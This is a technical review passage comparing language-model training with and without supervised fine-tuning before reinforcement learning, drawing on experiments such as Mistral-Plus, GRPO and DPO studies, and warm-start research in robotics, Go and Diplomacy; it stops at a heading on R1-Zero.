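In *Balancing Enhancement, Harmlessness, and General Capabilities*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues at ByteDance (2024) tried to turn the Mistral 7B base model into an assistant using only preference signals and reinforcement learning. They called the result Mistral-Plus. They built their reward model from the same base model and trained it on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. They found they had to favour short answers, because otherwise the reward could rise while the answers simply grew longer.

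Mistral-Plus kept the base model's abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 56.29%, compared with 56.24% for the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the score rose from 39.88% to 45.41%. Mistral-Plus also scored 6.92 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, slightly above Mistral-Instruct's 6.84.

Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against SFT, because Mistral-Instruct scored only 29.22% on MMLU. But Mistral-Instruct had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT. The score is also suspiciously close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may often have failed to answer in the expected form. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports 60.92% on MMLU for another SFT version of Mistral 7B. The testing set-up was different, but SFT clearly doesn't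 have to halve a model's score.

Mistral-Instruct is also a weak baseline for conversation, since its own base model outperformed it when given a good prompt. A lead of 0.08 points over it on MT-Bench therefore shows that direct RLHF can produce a competent chat model, but is weak evidence that direct RLHF beats the usual method.

The evidence on safety is even weaker. Zheng and colleagues took 295 prompts that typically lead a model to a particular swear word and measured the probability of that word and a few others. Mistral-Plus gave them lower probabilities than Mistral-Instruct did. The test doesn't cover other unsafe behavior, such as explaining how to commit a crime.

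The team had the model that would have made a fair comparison, a Mistral trained with SFT and then RLHF on the same preference data. They used it to illustrate answers about automated content moderation but left it out of their benchmark results.

### The closest thing to a matched test

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, both directly and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). During SFT, each model learned to imitate about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

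Both routes used the same 7,560 prompts from real users and the same reward model, and both ran for 120 training steps. The main algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the group-average method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

Bhaskar and colleagues trained some models to write out a plan before answering, which they call thinking, and others to answer immediately. The reward model scored only the final answer. The direct models got the format from a template much like R1-Zero's. These are the results with thinking:

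| Model and training | Chat | Creative writing | Obscure facts | Following constraints | General knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | −28.7 | 31.8 | 20.7 | 16.7 | 26.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama, SFT only | 11.5 | 75.1 | 30.5 | 17.0 | 61.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama, SFT then GRPO | 35.4 | 80.9 | 30.3 | 15.6 | 61.7 | 42.1 |
| Llama, GRPO only | 15.6 | 49.0 | 31.2 | 18.0 | 56.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen, base | −20.8 | 36.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 | 59.9 | 10.6 |
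| Qwen, SFT only | 18.8 | 69.5 | 22.0 | 21.1 | 62.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen, SFT then GRPO | 34.7 | 65.7 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 67.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, GRPO only | 29.0 | 54.0 | 24.2 | 18.0 | 71.8 | 36.4 |

The chat column averages three benchmarks, and the last column averages all seven. Chat scores can be negative because one benchmark, WildBench, runs from −100 to 100.

With thinking, models trained with SFT first scored higher overall than models trained without it, by 13.4 points for Llama and 3.8 for Qwen. Without thinking, the gaps were 15.1 and 5.2. About two thirds of Llama's gap with thinking comes from WildBench, whose scale is twice as wide as the others, and from creative writing, where the model trained without SFT was 32 points behind.

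The direct models still did slightly better on obscure facts in all four comparisons, with and without thinking. The direct Qwen model with thinking was also 4.5 points ahead on general knowledge and tied on AlpacaEval 2, one of the chat benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the Llama base model, raising its average by 27 points, compared with 11 for the SFT model, which had less room to improve. Since all the runs stopped after 120 steps, longer training might have narrowed the gap. A better prompt might also have helped, because the direct models' template contained no example exchanges like those in URIAL.

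Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that the gap was so much smaller for Qwen because its developers had already tuned it more heavily towards benchmarks like these. If so, Qwen's base model already had some of what Llama had to learn from SFT, so it lost less by skipping that stage.

### Is it SFT, or is it the teacher?

The SFT models were trained on 6,000 answers from a much stronger model, while the direct models were trained only on their own answers and a score for each. This gave the SFT models an advantage that has little to do with the order of training.

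Most of Llama's lead in creative writing existed before any reinforcement learning, since the model with SFT alone already scored 75.1. Meta's official assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored only 55.0, not far above the direct model's 49.0, even though its long training pipeline included SFT and used more than 25 million examples. When Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned that assistant on the same Gemini answers, its score rose to 78.7. The same fine-tuning raised Qwen's official assistant from 49.8 to 71.0.

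The creative-writing gap seems to come mostly from imitating Gemini. A model can go through a lot of SFT without gaining this skill, or at least the style that GPT-4.1, the judge, scores highly. Replacing Gemini's answers with GPT-4.1-mini's made little difference to Llama's final average (42.4 instead of 42.1), but GPT-4.1-mini is also a strong teacher. Separating the effect of SFT from that of the teacher would require fine-tuning a base model on answers no better than its own, perhaps ones it had written with a URIAL-style prompt, and then running the same reinforcement learning.

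Direct training looks much better when compared with the official assistants, which never saw Gemini's answers. The direct Llama model beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 15.6 to 10.1 on chat, but trailed it 56.2 to 70.0 on general knowledge and 28.7 to 30.8 on the overall average. The direct Qwen model beat its official counterpart 29.0 to 23.1 on chat and was slightly ahead overall.

The chat scores call for caution because they come from language models, which may favor some of the same features as the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues checked for this in their SFT-first Llama models. During GRPO, the thinking model's answers grew by 170 words on average. The share of answers containing self-praise (such as "comprehensive") rose by 22 percentage points, and the share ending with an offer to continue the conversation rose by 23. Human graders did prefer this model to its non-thinking counterpart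 and to a much larger Llama assistant, but they compared answers to only 50 prompts and saw none from the direct models. The direct models probably changed in similar ways, since they were trained against the same reward model.

The choice of reward model also matters about as much as the SFT stage. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave their SFT-first Llama a weaker reward model, its chat score was only 14.8, slightly below that of the direct model trained with the better one. Training a base model on a preference score also worked better than rewarding it for resembling good answers. Another group had trained the Llama base model with rewards for word overlap with reference answers, and it averaged 11.6 on the chat and creative-writing benchmarks, compared with 24.0 for the direct model trained on a preference score.

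### The algorithm matters more without SFT

GRPO was the most favourable choice for direct training. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO and with a version of DPO in which the model's own answers supplied the pairs. The overall averages, again with thinking, were:

| Starting model | GRPO | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama after SFT | 42.1 | 39.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama base | 28.7 | 25.6 | 4.3 |
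| Qwen after SFT | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen base | 36.4 | 10.0 | 22.9 |

The best and worst algorithms were at most 6 points apart when training started after SFT, but about 25 points apart when it started from a base model. From the base models, PPO improved Llama but barely changed Qwen's score, which went from 10.6 to 10.0. DPO improved Qwen a good deal and Llama very little.

The DPO result makes sense given how the preference pairs were generated. Bhaskar and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from the starting model once, before training began. When that model is the Llama base model, even the better answer in a pair is usually poor, and the pairs don't improve as the model does, whereas GRPO samples new answers throughout training.

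The PPO result is harder to explain. PPO's critic has to learn to predict rewards from scratch, while GRPO has no critic, but this difference doesn't explain why PPO succeeded with Llama. Whatever the cause, skipping SFT is riskier because success depends more on the rest of the training recipe, and one algorithm's failure without SFT is weak evidence about how others would perform.

### Offline training and the missing format

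Offline preference training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, usually does worse when it starts from a base model. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this in over 1,000 fine-tuning runs, splitting totals of 100 to 20,000 training examples between SFT and preference data in different proportions. They tested the resulting models on summarising, general helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics.

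With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more, it was better to shift most of the budget to preferences. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. But removing SFT entirely made results worse. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter models gained little or nothing from DPO alone. At 8 billion, DPO alone eventually improved summaries and instruction-following, where style matters a lot, but it helped only modestly with mathematics. Using less than a tenth of the budget for SFT improved results on GSM8K by 15–20%.

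To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of each model's GSM8K answers. They noted whether the answer was right, whether it contained any step-by-step reasoning, and whether it followed the exact layout in the instructions, with numbered steps and the final number on its own line. The base model often ignored the instructions and gave a bare answer. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, it reasoned in steps more often but still didn't follow the layout, and it got hardly any more answers right. The model trained on 1,000 SFT examples and then 9,000 preference pairs did much better on all three measures.

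In one of the problems, a woman can buy either a pair of boots or two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model just answered $200. The DPO-only model wrote a numbered list, set up the wrong sum and then repeated a meaningless line over and over. The SFT-only model laid out its steps clearly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. The model trained with both SFT and DPO got the right answer.

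Raghavendra and colleagues blame DPO's penalty on departures from the reference model, since step-by-step solutions are a large departure for a base model. In support, they found that weakening the penalty with a smaller β improved mathematics results, but the improvement was small. The way they built their data suggests another explanation. The answers in their mathematics pairs came from a Llama model that had already had SFT on 1,000 solutions in the required layout, so in many pairs both answers probably followed it. DPO learns only from the difference between two answers, so those pairs could teach very little about the layout, whereas a single SFT example shows it directly.

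If that is right, preferences can teach a format, but only if some comparisons pair an answer that has it with one that doesn't. It also means that the "no SFT" runs still depended on SFT, because their training data came from an SFT model.

### Which offline methods can do without SFT?

Saeidi and colleagues compared four offline methods (DPO, KTO, CPO and identity preference optimization, or IPO) on Mistral 7B, each with and without a prior SFT stage. IPO resembles DPO but trains the model toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so that the model doesn't keep widening it. All four methods used about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset.

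Without SFT, the DPO and IPO models scored worse on MT-Bench than a model trained only with SFT, while the KTO and CPO models scored about as well as it did. The DPO result matches earlier work on Zephyr, a 2023 chat model built from Mistral 7B with the same SFT and preference datasets. According to Saeidi and colleagues, Zephyr's developers also found that DPO needed SFT first.

On the academic tests, by contrast, most methods scored higher without SFT. On GSM8K, DPO scored 36.0% without SFT and 30.6% with it, KTO scored 42.2% without and 34.7% with, and only IPO did worse without SFT. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, all four methods scored between 50% and 53% without SFT and between 41% and 46% with it.

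This seems to contradict the budget study, in which DPO without SFT did badly at mathematics. The results probably differ because Saeidi and colleagues put five worked examples before every GSM8K question, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues used none. The examples show the model how to lay out an answer, which the DPO-only model in the budget study had failed to learn. A model can therefore do fine on a benchmark with examples in the prompt and still be a poor assistant for someone who types in a question without them.

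Saeidi and colleagues also don't report scores for the base model, so it is unclear whether direct training improved mathematics and truthfulness or SFT made them worse. They trained for only one pass over the data at a low learning rate. The DPO model's good academic scores and poor conversation are what one would expect if this training had barely changed the base model.

### Imitation inside the preference loss

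KTO and CPO managed without SFT, unlike DPO and IPO. CPO could do so because its loss already contains the SFT loss.

ORPO, the method from Hong and colleagues, is built in the same way. It starts from the odds of an answer,

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

where $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. The full loss is

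$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual imitation loss on the preferred answer $y_w$, averaged over its tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison with the rejected answer $y_l$.

That weight is small; Hong and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ for Mistral 7B. Suppose that $P_\theta$ is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one. Differentiating the loss with respect to $\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ gives a push of 1 from the imitation term and 0.08 from the preference term. Imitation therefore supplies over 90% of the push toward the preferred answer, while the preference term mainly keeps the rejected one unlikely.

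ORPO works well. Mistral 7B trained with it scored 7.32 on MT-Bench, above the 6.92 that Zheng and colleagues reported for Mistral-Plus, and 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, above Zephyr's 11.0%. Hong and colleagues also report large wins over their own models trained with SFT and then DPO, but those baselines look weak, and the Llama-2 baseline produced text that they couldn't evaluate.

KTO is a less obvious case, because its loss has no separate SFT term. For an answer labelled desirable, the loss is

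$$1-\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z\right)$$

where $z$ is a baseline that depends on how far the model has moved from the reference overall. If one treats $z$ as fixed and writes $s$ for the value of the $\sigma$ term, the gradient is $-\beta s(1-s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This is the SFT gradient multiplied by a positive number. For half of its data, in other words, KTO does a weighted form of SFT on answers that others wrote. The other half pushes undesirable answers down.

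KTO, CPO and ORPO all penalise a fall in the preferred answer's probability, which DPO and IPO allow as long as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. Saeidi and colleagues used one base model and one dataset, so they can't prove that this difference explains their ranking of the methods, but it fits both the ranking and the theory.

However, KTO's built-in imitation has limits. When Raghavendra and colleagues used KTO instead of DPO for mathematics, a little SFT beforehand still made a large difference.

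## What does research on warm starts in robotics and control show?

Robots and game-playing programs offer cleaner tests of a warm start than language models do, because a simulator gives an exact score and a run takes little enough compute to repeat ten times with different random seeds. In these experiments, a warm start usually saves a lot of practice, but performance can drop sharply when the agent begins to learn from its own actions. In the game where human conventions matter most, starting from human play was not enough to preserve them.

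### From logged data to live practice

In offline-to-online reinforcement learning, an agent learns first from a fixed log of past behaviour, which might come from people or an older controller, and then from its own actions. Each log entry records the situation (the state), the action taken, the reward, and the next state. Behaviour cloning, the most similar method to SFT, imitates the logged actions and ignores the rewards. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, so it can sometimes produce a better policy than the one that generated the log.

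Most of these methods train a second network alongside the policy. This value function, or critic, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. It learns by moving its estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would take there, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Each estimate therefore depends on another estimate, and an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

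During live practice, the agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Whether a developer also loads the old log into this buffer matters a great deal.

### Why performance collapses at the switch

Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied the switch on simulated robots that walk, run and hop. Their basic algorithm, TD3, adjusts the policy towards whatever actions the critic rates highest. For the offline stage they used TD3-BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the logged actions:

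$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))-(a-\pi_\theta(s))^2\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the stored data and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the critic's estimate relative to the penalty. They trained each agent this way for 500,000 offline steps, then for 200,000 online steps with either TD3-BC or plain TD3. Switching to plain TD3 removed only the penalty.

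With the penalty, training was stable but slow. On one log from a running robot, the score rose only from 46.9 to 48.7, while plain TD3's score rose from 47.0 to 69.7. Random behaviour scores about 0 on this scale and an expert about 100. But on several logs, plain TD3's performance fell steeply as soon as live practice began, a failure known as policy collapse.

Luo and colleagues blame a critic that overestimates the value of states missing from its training data. Suppose a hopping robot's usual push is worth 50, and the critic's estimate is correct. A harder push makes the robot fall and is worth only 20, but the log has no examples of it, and the critic's estimate is 70. The penalty kept the policy near the usual push. Without it, the policy moves to the harder push and the robot falls, which produces the first data that could correct the critic's estimate.

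A more varied log makes such mistakes less likely. Half of the logs came from a single partly trained agent. The other half contained everything such an agent had done up to that point, including its poor early attempts. The two kinds led to similar performance before the switch, but afterwards the performance of agents trained on the narrower logs fell further and took longer to recover. Luo and colleagues advise showing the critic both good and bad actions during pretraining. This is a warning about curated data in general, because the logs with better average behaviour prepared agents less well for live practice.

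Agents that started from scratch still did worse over the same 200,000 steps than agents with offline pretraining. In these tasks, the warm start was worth keeping despite the collapse, but the switch needs careful handling.

The remedy they propose, TD3-C, allows the policy to go anywhere but only in small steps:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[(\pi_\theta(s)-\pi_{\theta'}(s))^2\right]\le\epsilon$$

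where $\theta'$ is a copy of the policy that trails slightly behind the current one, and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001. TD3-BC ties the policy to stored actions, whereas TD3-C ties it to its own recent past, which moves along as the policy improves.

TD3-C made training steadier, but with the old log in the buffer, plain TD3 finished slightly ahead on all eight logs. TD3-C could also still collapse on one of them, from a simulated four-legged robot. Without the old log, plain TD3 did worst on that robot, falling from 112 to 105, while TD3-C gained 5 points and TD3-BC gained 20. Caution usually reduces improvement somewhat, but it can produce the best result where the critic is badly wrong.

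### Values that are too low

A critic can also err in the opposite direction. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried discarding the log once live practice began, as is common elsewhere in machine learning. They tested three established algorithms, CQL, IQL and CalQL, in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm has to complete four tasks in a row. Performance dropped at the switch to live practice with all three algorithms. CQL and IQL fell to almost no successes and never recovered. CalQL, which its developers designed for the switch to live practice, recovered but then struggled to improve on its starting level.

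CQL and CalQL lower the estimated value of actions that the log doesn't contain, to prevent overestimates like TD3's. Suppose that early in live practice the agent reaches an unfamiliar state worth 50, which the critic values at only 10. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the critic's target for the previous state is $1+0.99\times10=10.9$, when it should be 50.5. Training on this target lowers the critic's estimate for the previous state, even if that estimate was correct, and the error then spreads to the states that lead to it. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. By the time the values recover, the policy has changed too much.

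Deliberate pessimism can't be the whole explanation, because IQL doesn't use it and its values also fell. The more general cause seems to be distribution shift. The critics fitted the new data well throughout, while their errors on the old data grew rapidly.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish *unlearning* from *forgetting*. Unlearning is a drop in performance at the start of live practice, from which the agent may recover. Forgetting is damage to the pretrained network so severe that recovery becomes nearly impossible. They argue that no method can avoid unlearning in every task, because in some tasks a tiny change in the action can turn success into failure. Unlike unlearning, forgetting makes pretraining pointless, but it can be avoided.

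Their method, Warm-Start RL, begins online training with a 5,000-step warmup in which the pretrained policy acts without being updated and adds its experience to an empty replay buffer. A standard online algorithm, with no pessimism or penalty, then trains the policy and the critic. The warmup data is similar enough to the original offline data for the critic's estimates on it to be reasonable, but it comes from the policy that training is about to change. Filling the buffer with random actions instead helped little. A 1,000-step warmup sometimes left training unstable, while a 20,000-step warmup slowed improvement on one of the kitchen tasks.

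Performance still dipped with Warm-Start RL, but it recovered quickly. On a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame, the pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warmup and 7 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20. A competing system, trained from scratch with the same log in its buffer, had no successes after 50 minutes.

Keeping the old log is therefore useful at the start, because it keeps the critic's estimates stable, but later it slows improvement. In three simulated tasks, agents that kept training on the log with CalQL improved more slowly than agents that started from scratch with the log in their buffers and used a standard online algorithm. Warm-Start RL usually beat both. This implies that a developer who only wants a higher score should make any anchor to old data temporary.

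Zhou and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its pretrained version, separately for states in the old log and states the agent met in the new task. With Warm-Start RL, the policy hardly changed in the states it now met, but it moved well away from its pretrained behaviour in the logged states. They regard this as harmless specialisation, since a maze log may cover every corner of the maze while the new task needs only one route. But if the pretrained behaviour in the other corners mattered for its own sake, the change would be a loss that the score doesn't measure.

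### What if only the policy has a warm start?

Behaviour cloning produces a policy but no critic. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, found that pairing a good policy with an untrained critic reliably ruins the policy. The policy learns from the critic's early estimates, which are close to noise.

Starting with a pretrained critic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues started from a running policy that scored 48 and compared a critic from offline training with three critics from a separate agent that had learned entirely by live practice. They took these three when that agent's own policy scored 12, 42 and 52. All three led to faster improvement and a higher final score than the offline critic, though with the one taken at 12, the score dropped at first. The offline critic was still underestimating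 unfamiliar actions after 500,000 steps of practice.

The method freezes the policy, lets it act with occasional random actions, and trains a new critic on the results before updating the policy. Agents trained without this stage did poorly and failed completely on the hard tasks. When the stage was included, policies from behaviour cloning reached the best success rates on three manipulation tasks, although performance still dropped briefly at first. Adding an imitation term to the policy's objective removed that drop but could also limit the final score.

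Robots built on language models have a similar problem. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, and developers usually train it by imitation. In *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) say that such a model can't perform much better than its demonstrations, a limit they call the "imitation ceiling". They add reinforcement learning after an intermediate stage that adjusts the critic to the model's own behaviour, and report that success rates rose by 79 percentage points. Later in training, their method moves the policy towards a target of the form $\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where the constant $\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$. This has the same form as the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, except that the reference $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the current policy, which changes at every update, so nothing keeps the robot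 close to the way it originally moved.

### When is the pretrained policy worth keeping?

Whether it is better to keep the pretrained network or the old log depends on the task. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping whichever performs better. In one maze task, about 10% of the logged attempts reached the goal, while the pretrained policy reached it about 25% of the time. Warm-Start RL, which keeps the policy and drops the log, did best there. In a task where a robot hand moves a ball, all 36 logged attempts succeeded, but the pretrained policy succeeded only 1% of the time. Starting from scratch with the log in the buffer did best on that task by a wide margin.

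The test of the rule covered 63 settings, made up of 21 combinations of task and log, each with three ways of pretraining. The pretrained policy was clearly better than the log in 32 settings, clearly worse in 23, and about equal in 8. The rule correctly predicted the winner or a tie in 45 settings and predicted the wrong winner in 3. In the other 15, it predicted a tie where one side won, or a winner where the two tied. Always predicting a win for the pretrained policy would have been right in only 27.

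The number of correct predictions depends somewhat on how large a gap between policy and log counts as a tie. Doubling the threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers it to 37. The rule is a good guide in clear cases, but it did badly where policy and log were about equal, with 2 correct out of 8, although the differences there were mostly small.

To analyse a single run, Li and colleagues split the best score it reaches into three parts:

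$$\text{best score}=\text{prior}+\text{degradation}+\text{improvement}$$

The prior is the score of the log or of the pretrained policy, whichever is higher. Degradation is how far performance falls below the prior at its worst, so it is never positive. Improvement is the rise from the lowest score to the highest. In the 32 settings where the pretrained policy was better, the prior averaged 0.619, with an expert at about 1. After 500,000 steps of practice, the averages work out as follows:

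| Method | Prior | Degradation | Improvement | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy, with warmup | 0.619 | −0.394 | 0.865 | 1.090 |
| Keep the policy and the cautious offline algorithm | 0.619 | −0.199 | 0.519 | 0.939 |
| Start from scratch, with the log in the buffer | 0.619 | −0.615 | 1.011 | 1.015 |

The cautious algorithm both lost and gained the least. Starting from scratch discarded almost all of the prior but eventually came within 0.08 of the warm start. The warm start had led by 0.21 after 50,000 steps, so most of its advantage in these tasks was temporary.

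In 13 of the 23 settings where the log was better than the policy, agents that started from a random network beat agents that started from the pretrained one when both trained on the log. Pretraining had made these networks less able to learn and had given them little benefit.

In 11 of the 21 combinations, behaviour cloning produced a policy that did worse than the logged data it imitated. For example, all 82 logged attempts to open a door succeeded, but the cloned policy never opened it. Small errors compound through the same distribution shift that weakens SFT.

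### How much human play survives?

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, is the best-known case of a skipped warm start. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017) left out the first stage for AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version also had an older network design, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of skipping imitation.

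AlphaGo Master is a better comparison. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes it as using the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero but starting from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Some of the difference may come from Master's hand-written features of the board position and its older way of evaluating positions. The match shows that imitation was unnecessary in Go and suggests, less firmly, that it did some harm.

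AlphaGo Zero developed a partly human style of play without learning from human games. It rediscovered standard corner sequences, known as joseki, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, notes that it progressed from beginners' sequences to advanced ones. Later it came to prefer variations that no professional had known. Human beginners learn early to capture stones with "ladders", but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network purely to imitate human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training. An agent can find good human habits without being shown them if they follow from the rules of the game, and it drops the habits that don't help it win.

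AlphaGo Zero also avoided the cold-start problem through self-play. A random player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games, so it always has some wins to learn from. A language model that fails every attempt at a hard mathematics problem has no successes to learn from.

Diplomacy is a harder test, because its seven players have to cooperate to win. In the version without messages, they can signal their intentions only through their moves, so a player has to know how the others usually interpret a move. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compared agents that used human games in different ways. DORA learned from scratch by self-play. DNVI learned in a similar way but started from networks trained on human games. Two versions of an agent called Diplodocus stayed tied to human play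 throughout training, with each player maximising

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i\right]$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected result against the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, $\tau_i$ is a fixed policy that imitates humans, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tie. This is the KL penalty from RLHF with an imitation policy as the reference model.

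| Agent | Use of human games | Average score against mixed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | none | 13% |
| DNVI | as a starting point | 15% |
| Diplodocus | as a fixed reference throughout | 28–29% |

With seven players, an average player scores about 14%. Starting from human play raised DNVI's score by about two points, barely more than the margin of error, while a permanent tie to human play doubled the score. Bakhtin and colleagues also measured how often each agent's most likely move matched the human's move. DORA and DNVI both moved further from human play as training went on. The version of Diplodocus with the stronger tie became much better at the game while still predicting human moves well.

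Games against people gave a similar result. In a tournament with 62 human participants, that version came first among players with at least five games, and DORA came 32nd out of 43. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where nobody needs to cooperate, so its weakness was dealing with human partners rather than calculation. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports the same problem in an earlier project, where cooperation broke down when reinforcement learning started from an agent that imitated humans.

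This is the most relevant result in the control literature for a language model's character. In theory, the final result of KL-penalised training depends on the reference model, not the starting model, and long training in Diplomacy was consistent with this. If SFT supplies only the starting point, a long run with a weak penalty or none could erase much of the manner it taught. A developer who skips SFT but penalises departures from a well-chosen reference might keep more of that manner.

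### How much of this carries over to language models?

The mechanism behind policy collapse depends on a faulty critic, so it can't operate in GRPO or DPO, which have no critic. PPO has one, but the danger is smaller than with TD3. TD3 moves the policy towards whichever actions the critic rates highest, including untried ones. PPO mainly uses the critic as a baseline for rewards the model has received. A bad critic makes PPO's updates noisier and can bias them, but it can't easily make an untried answer look excellent.

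The experiment by Xiao and colleagues is the closest parallel to PPO on a language model, because it combines a capable policy with an untrained critic. It suggests that freezing the model for a while and training only the critic on the model's answers could be a useful precaution in direct training with PPO, and one that takes little compute. It is uncertain whether this would have prevented the failure of PPO's run on the Qwen base model.

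GRPO has no critic, but a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text can mislead it in much the same way. These errors are worse in one respect, because real rewards from live practice gradually correct a critic, while nothing corrects a fixed reward model. If the reward model gives a high score to some odd habit of a base model, training will produce more of that habit. The equivalent of Warm-Start RL's warmup would be to sample answers from the base model and have people compare them before training begins. InstructGPT's recipe already did this for its SFT model, since most of its comparisons were between that model's own answers.

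Comparisons with agents trained from scratch overstate the harm that skipping SFT would do, because a base model already has a warm start from pretraining. Luo and colleagues' agents without a warm start began as random networks that couldn't take a step. A base model is more like the Diplomacy agent DNVI than DORA. Despite its name, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. Skipping SFT removes only a second, narrower stage of imitation, and none of these control experiments tests that.

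The shrinking lead in Li and colleagues' results may carry over better. Their warm starts were far ahead early but only a little ahead after ten times as much practice, which makes it more plausible that longer runs would have narrowed the gap in Bhaskar and colleagues' chat experiment. A developer could also easily apply Li and colleagues' rule by having a reward model score both the SFT examples and the SFT model's own answers to the same prompts. If the examples score much higher, as they probably do when a far stronger model wrote them, the rule favours continuing to train on them during reinforcement learning. It might even favour doing so from the base model, without a separate SFT stage.

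Nearly all of these experiments measure return, the total reward an agent collects. A policy whose return collapses and then recovers counts as a success even if the robot now walks quite differently. That change doesn't matter for the robot, but a language model's behaviour is part of what its developers want to preserve. Warm-Start RL's policy moved furthest from its pretrained behaviour in states that online training no longer reached. An SFT dataset may cover grief, medical worries and requests for help with a crime, while the reinforcement learning that follows covers only mathematics. If language models behave like these robots, how they respond to the omitted topics could change without affecting the training score. Tests of character should therefore include prompts unlike those used in reinforcement learning.

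The Diplomacy experiments measured something closer to character, but DORA and DNVI trained with copies of themselves, so no person or record of human judgment corrected their drift from human conventions. A reward model trained on people's preferences does correct a language model's drift, but only in the traits those preferences cover. Verifiable rewards provide no such correction, so the drift seen in Diplomacy is a better guide to training with them than to training with a preference-based reward model.

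## Does skipping the warm start make language-model training collapse?

Skipping SFT doesn't generally make training collapse. Base models with 7 billion parameters or more have learned mathematics through reinforcement learning alone, although their reasoning can be hard to read. Training is much more likely to collapse or make little progress when the task requires a format the base model rarely produces, such as calls to a search engine. SFT also causes failures, because it can lock a model into habits that later training doesn't reward.

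Several papers in this area call an instruction-tuned model their "base" model. The developer has already applied SFT to such a model, so an experiment that starts from one tests whether a second round of SFT helps and can't show what happens without any SFT.

### What went wrong with R1-Zero

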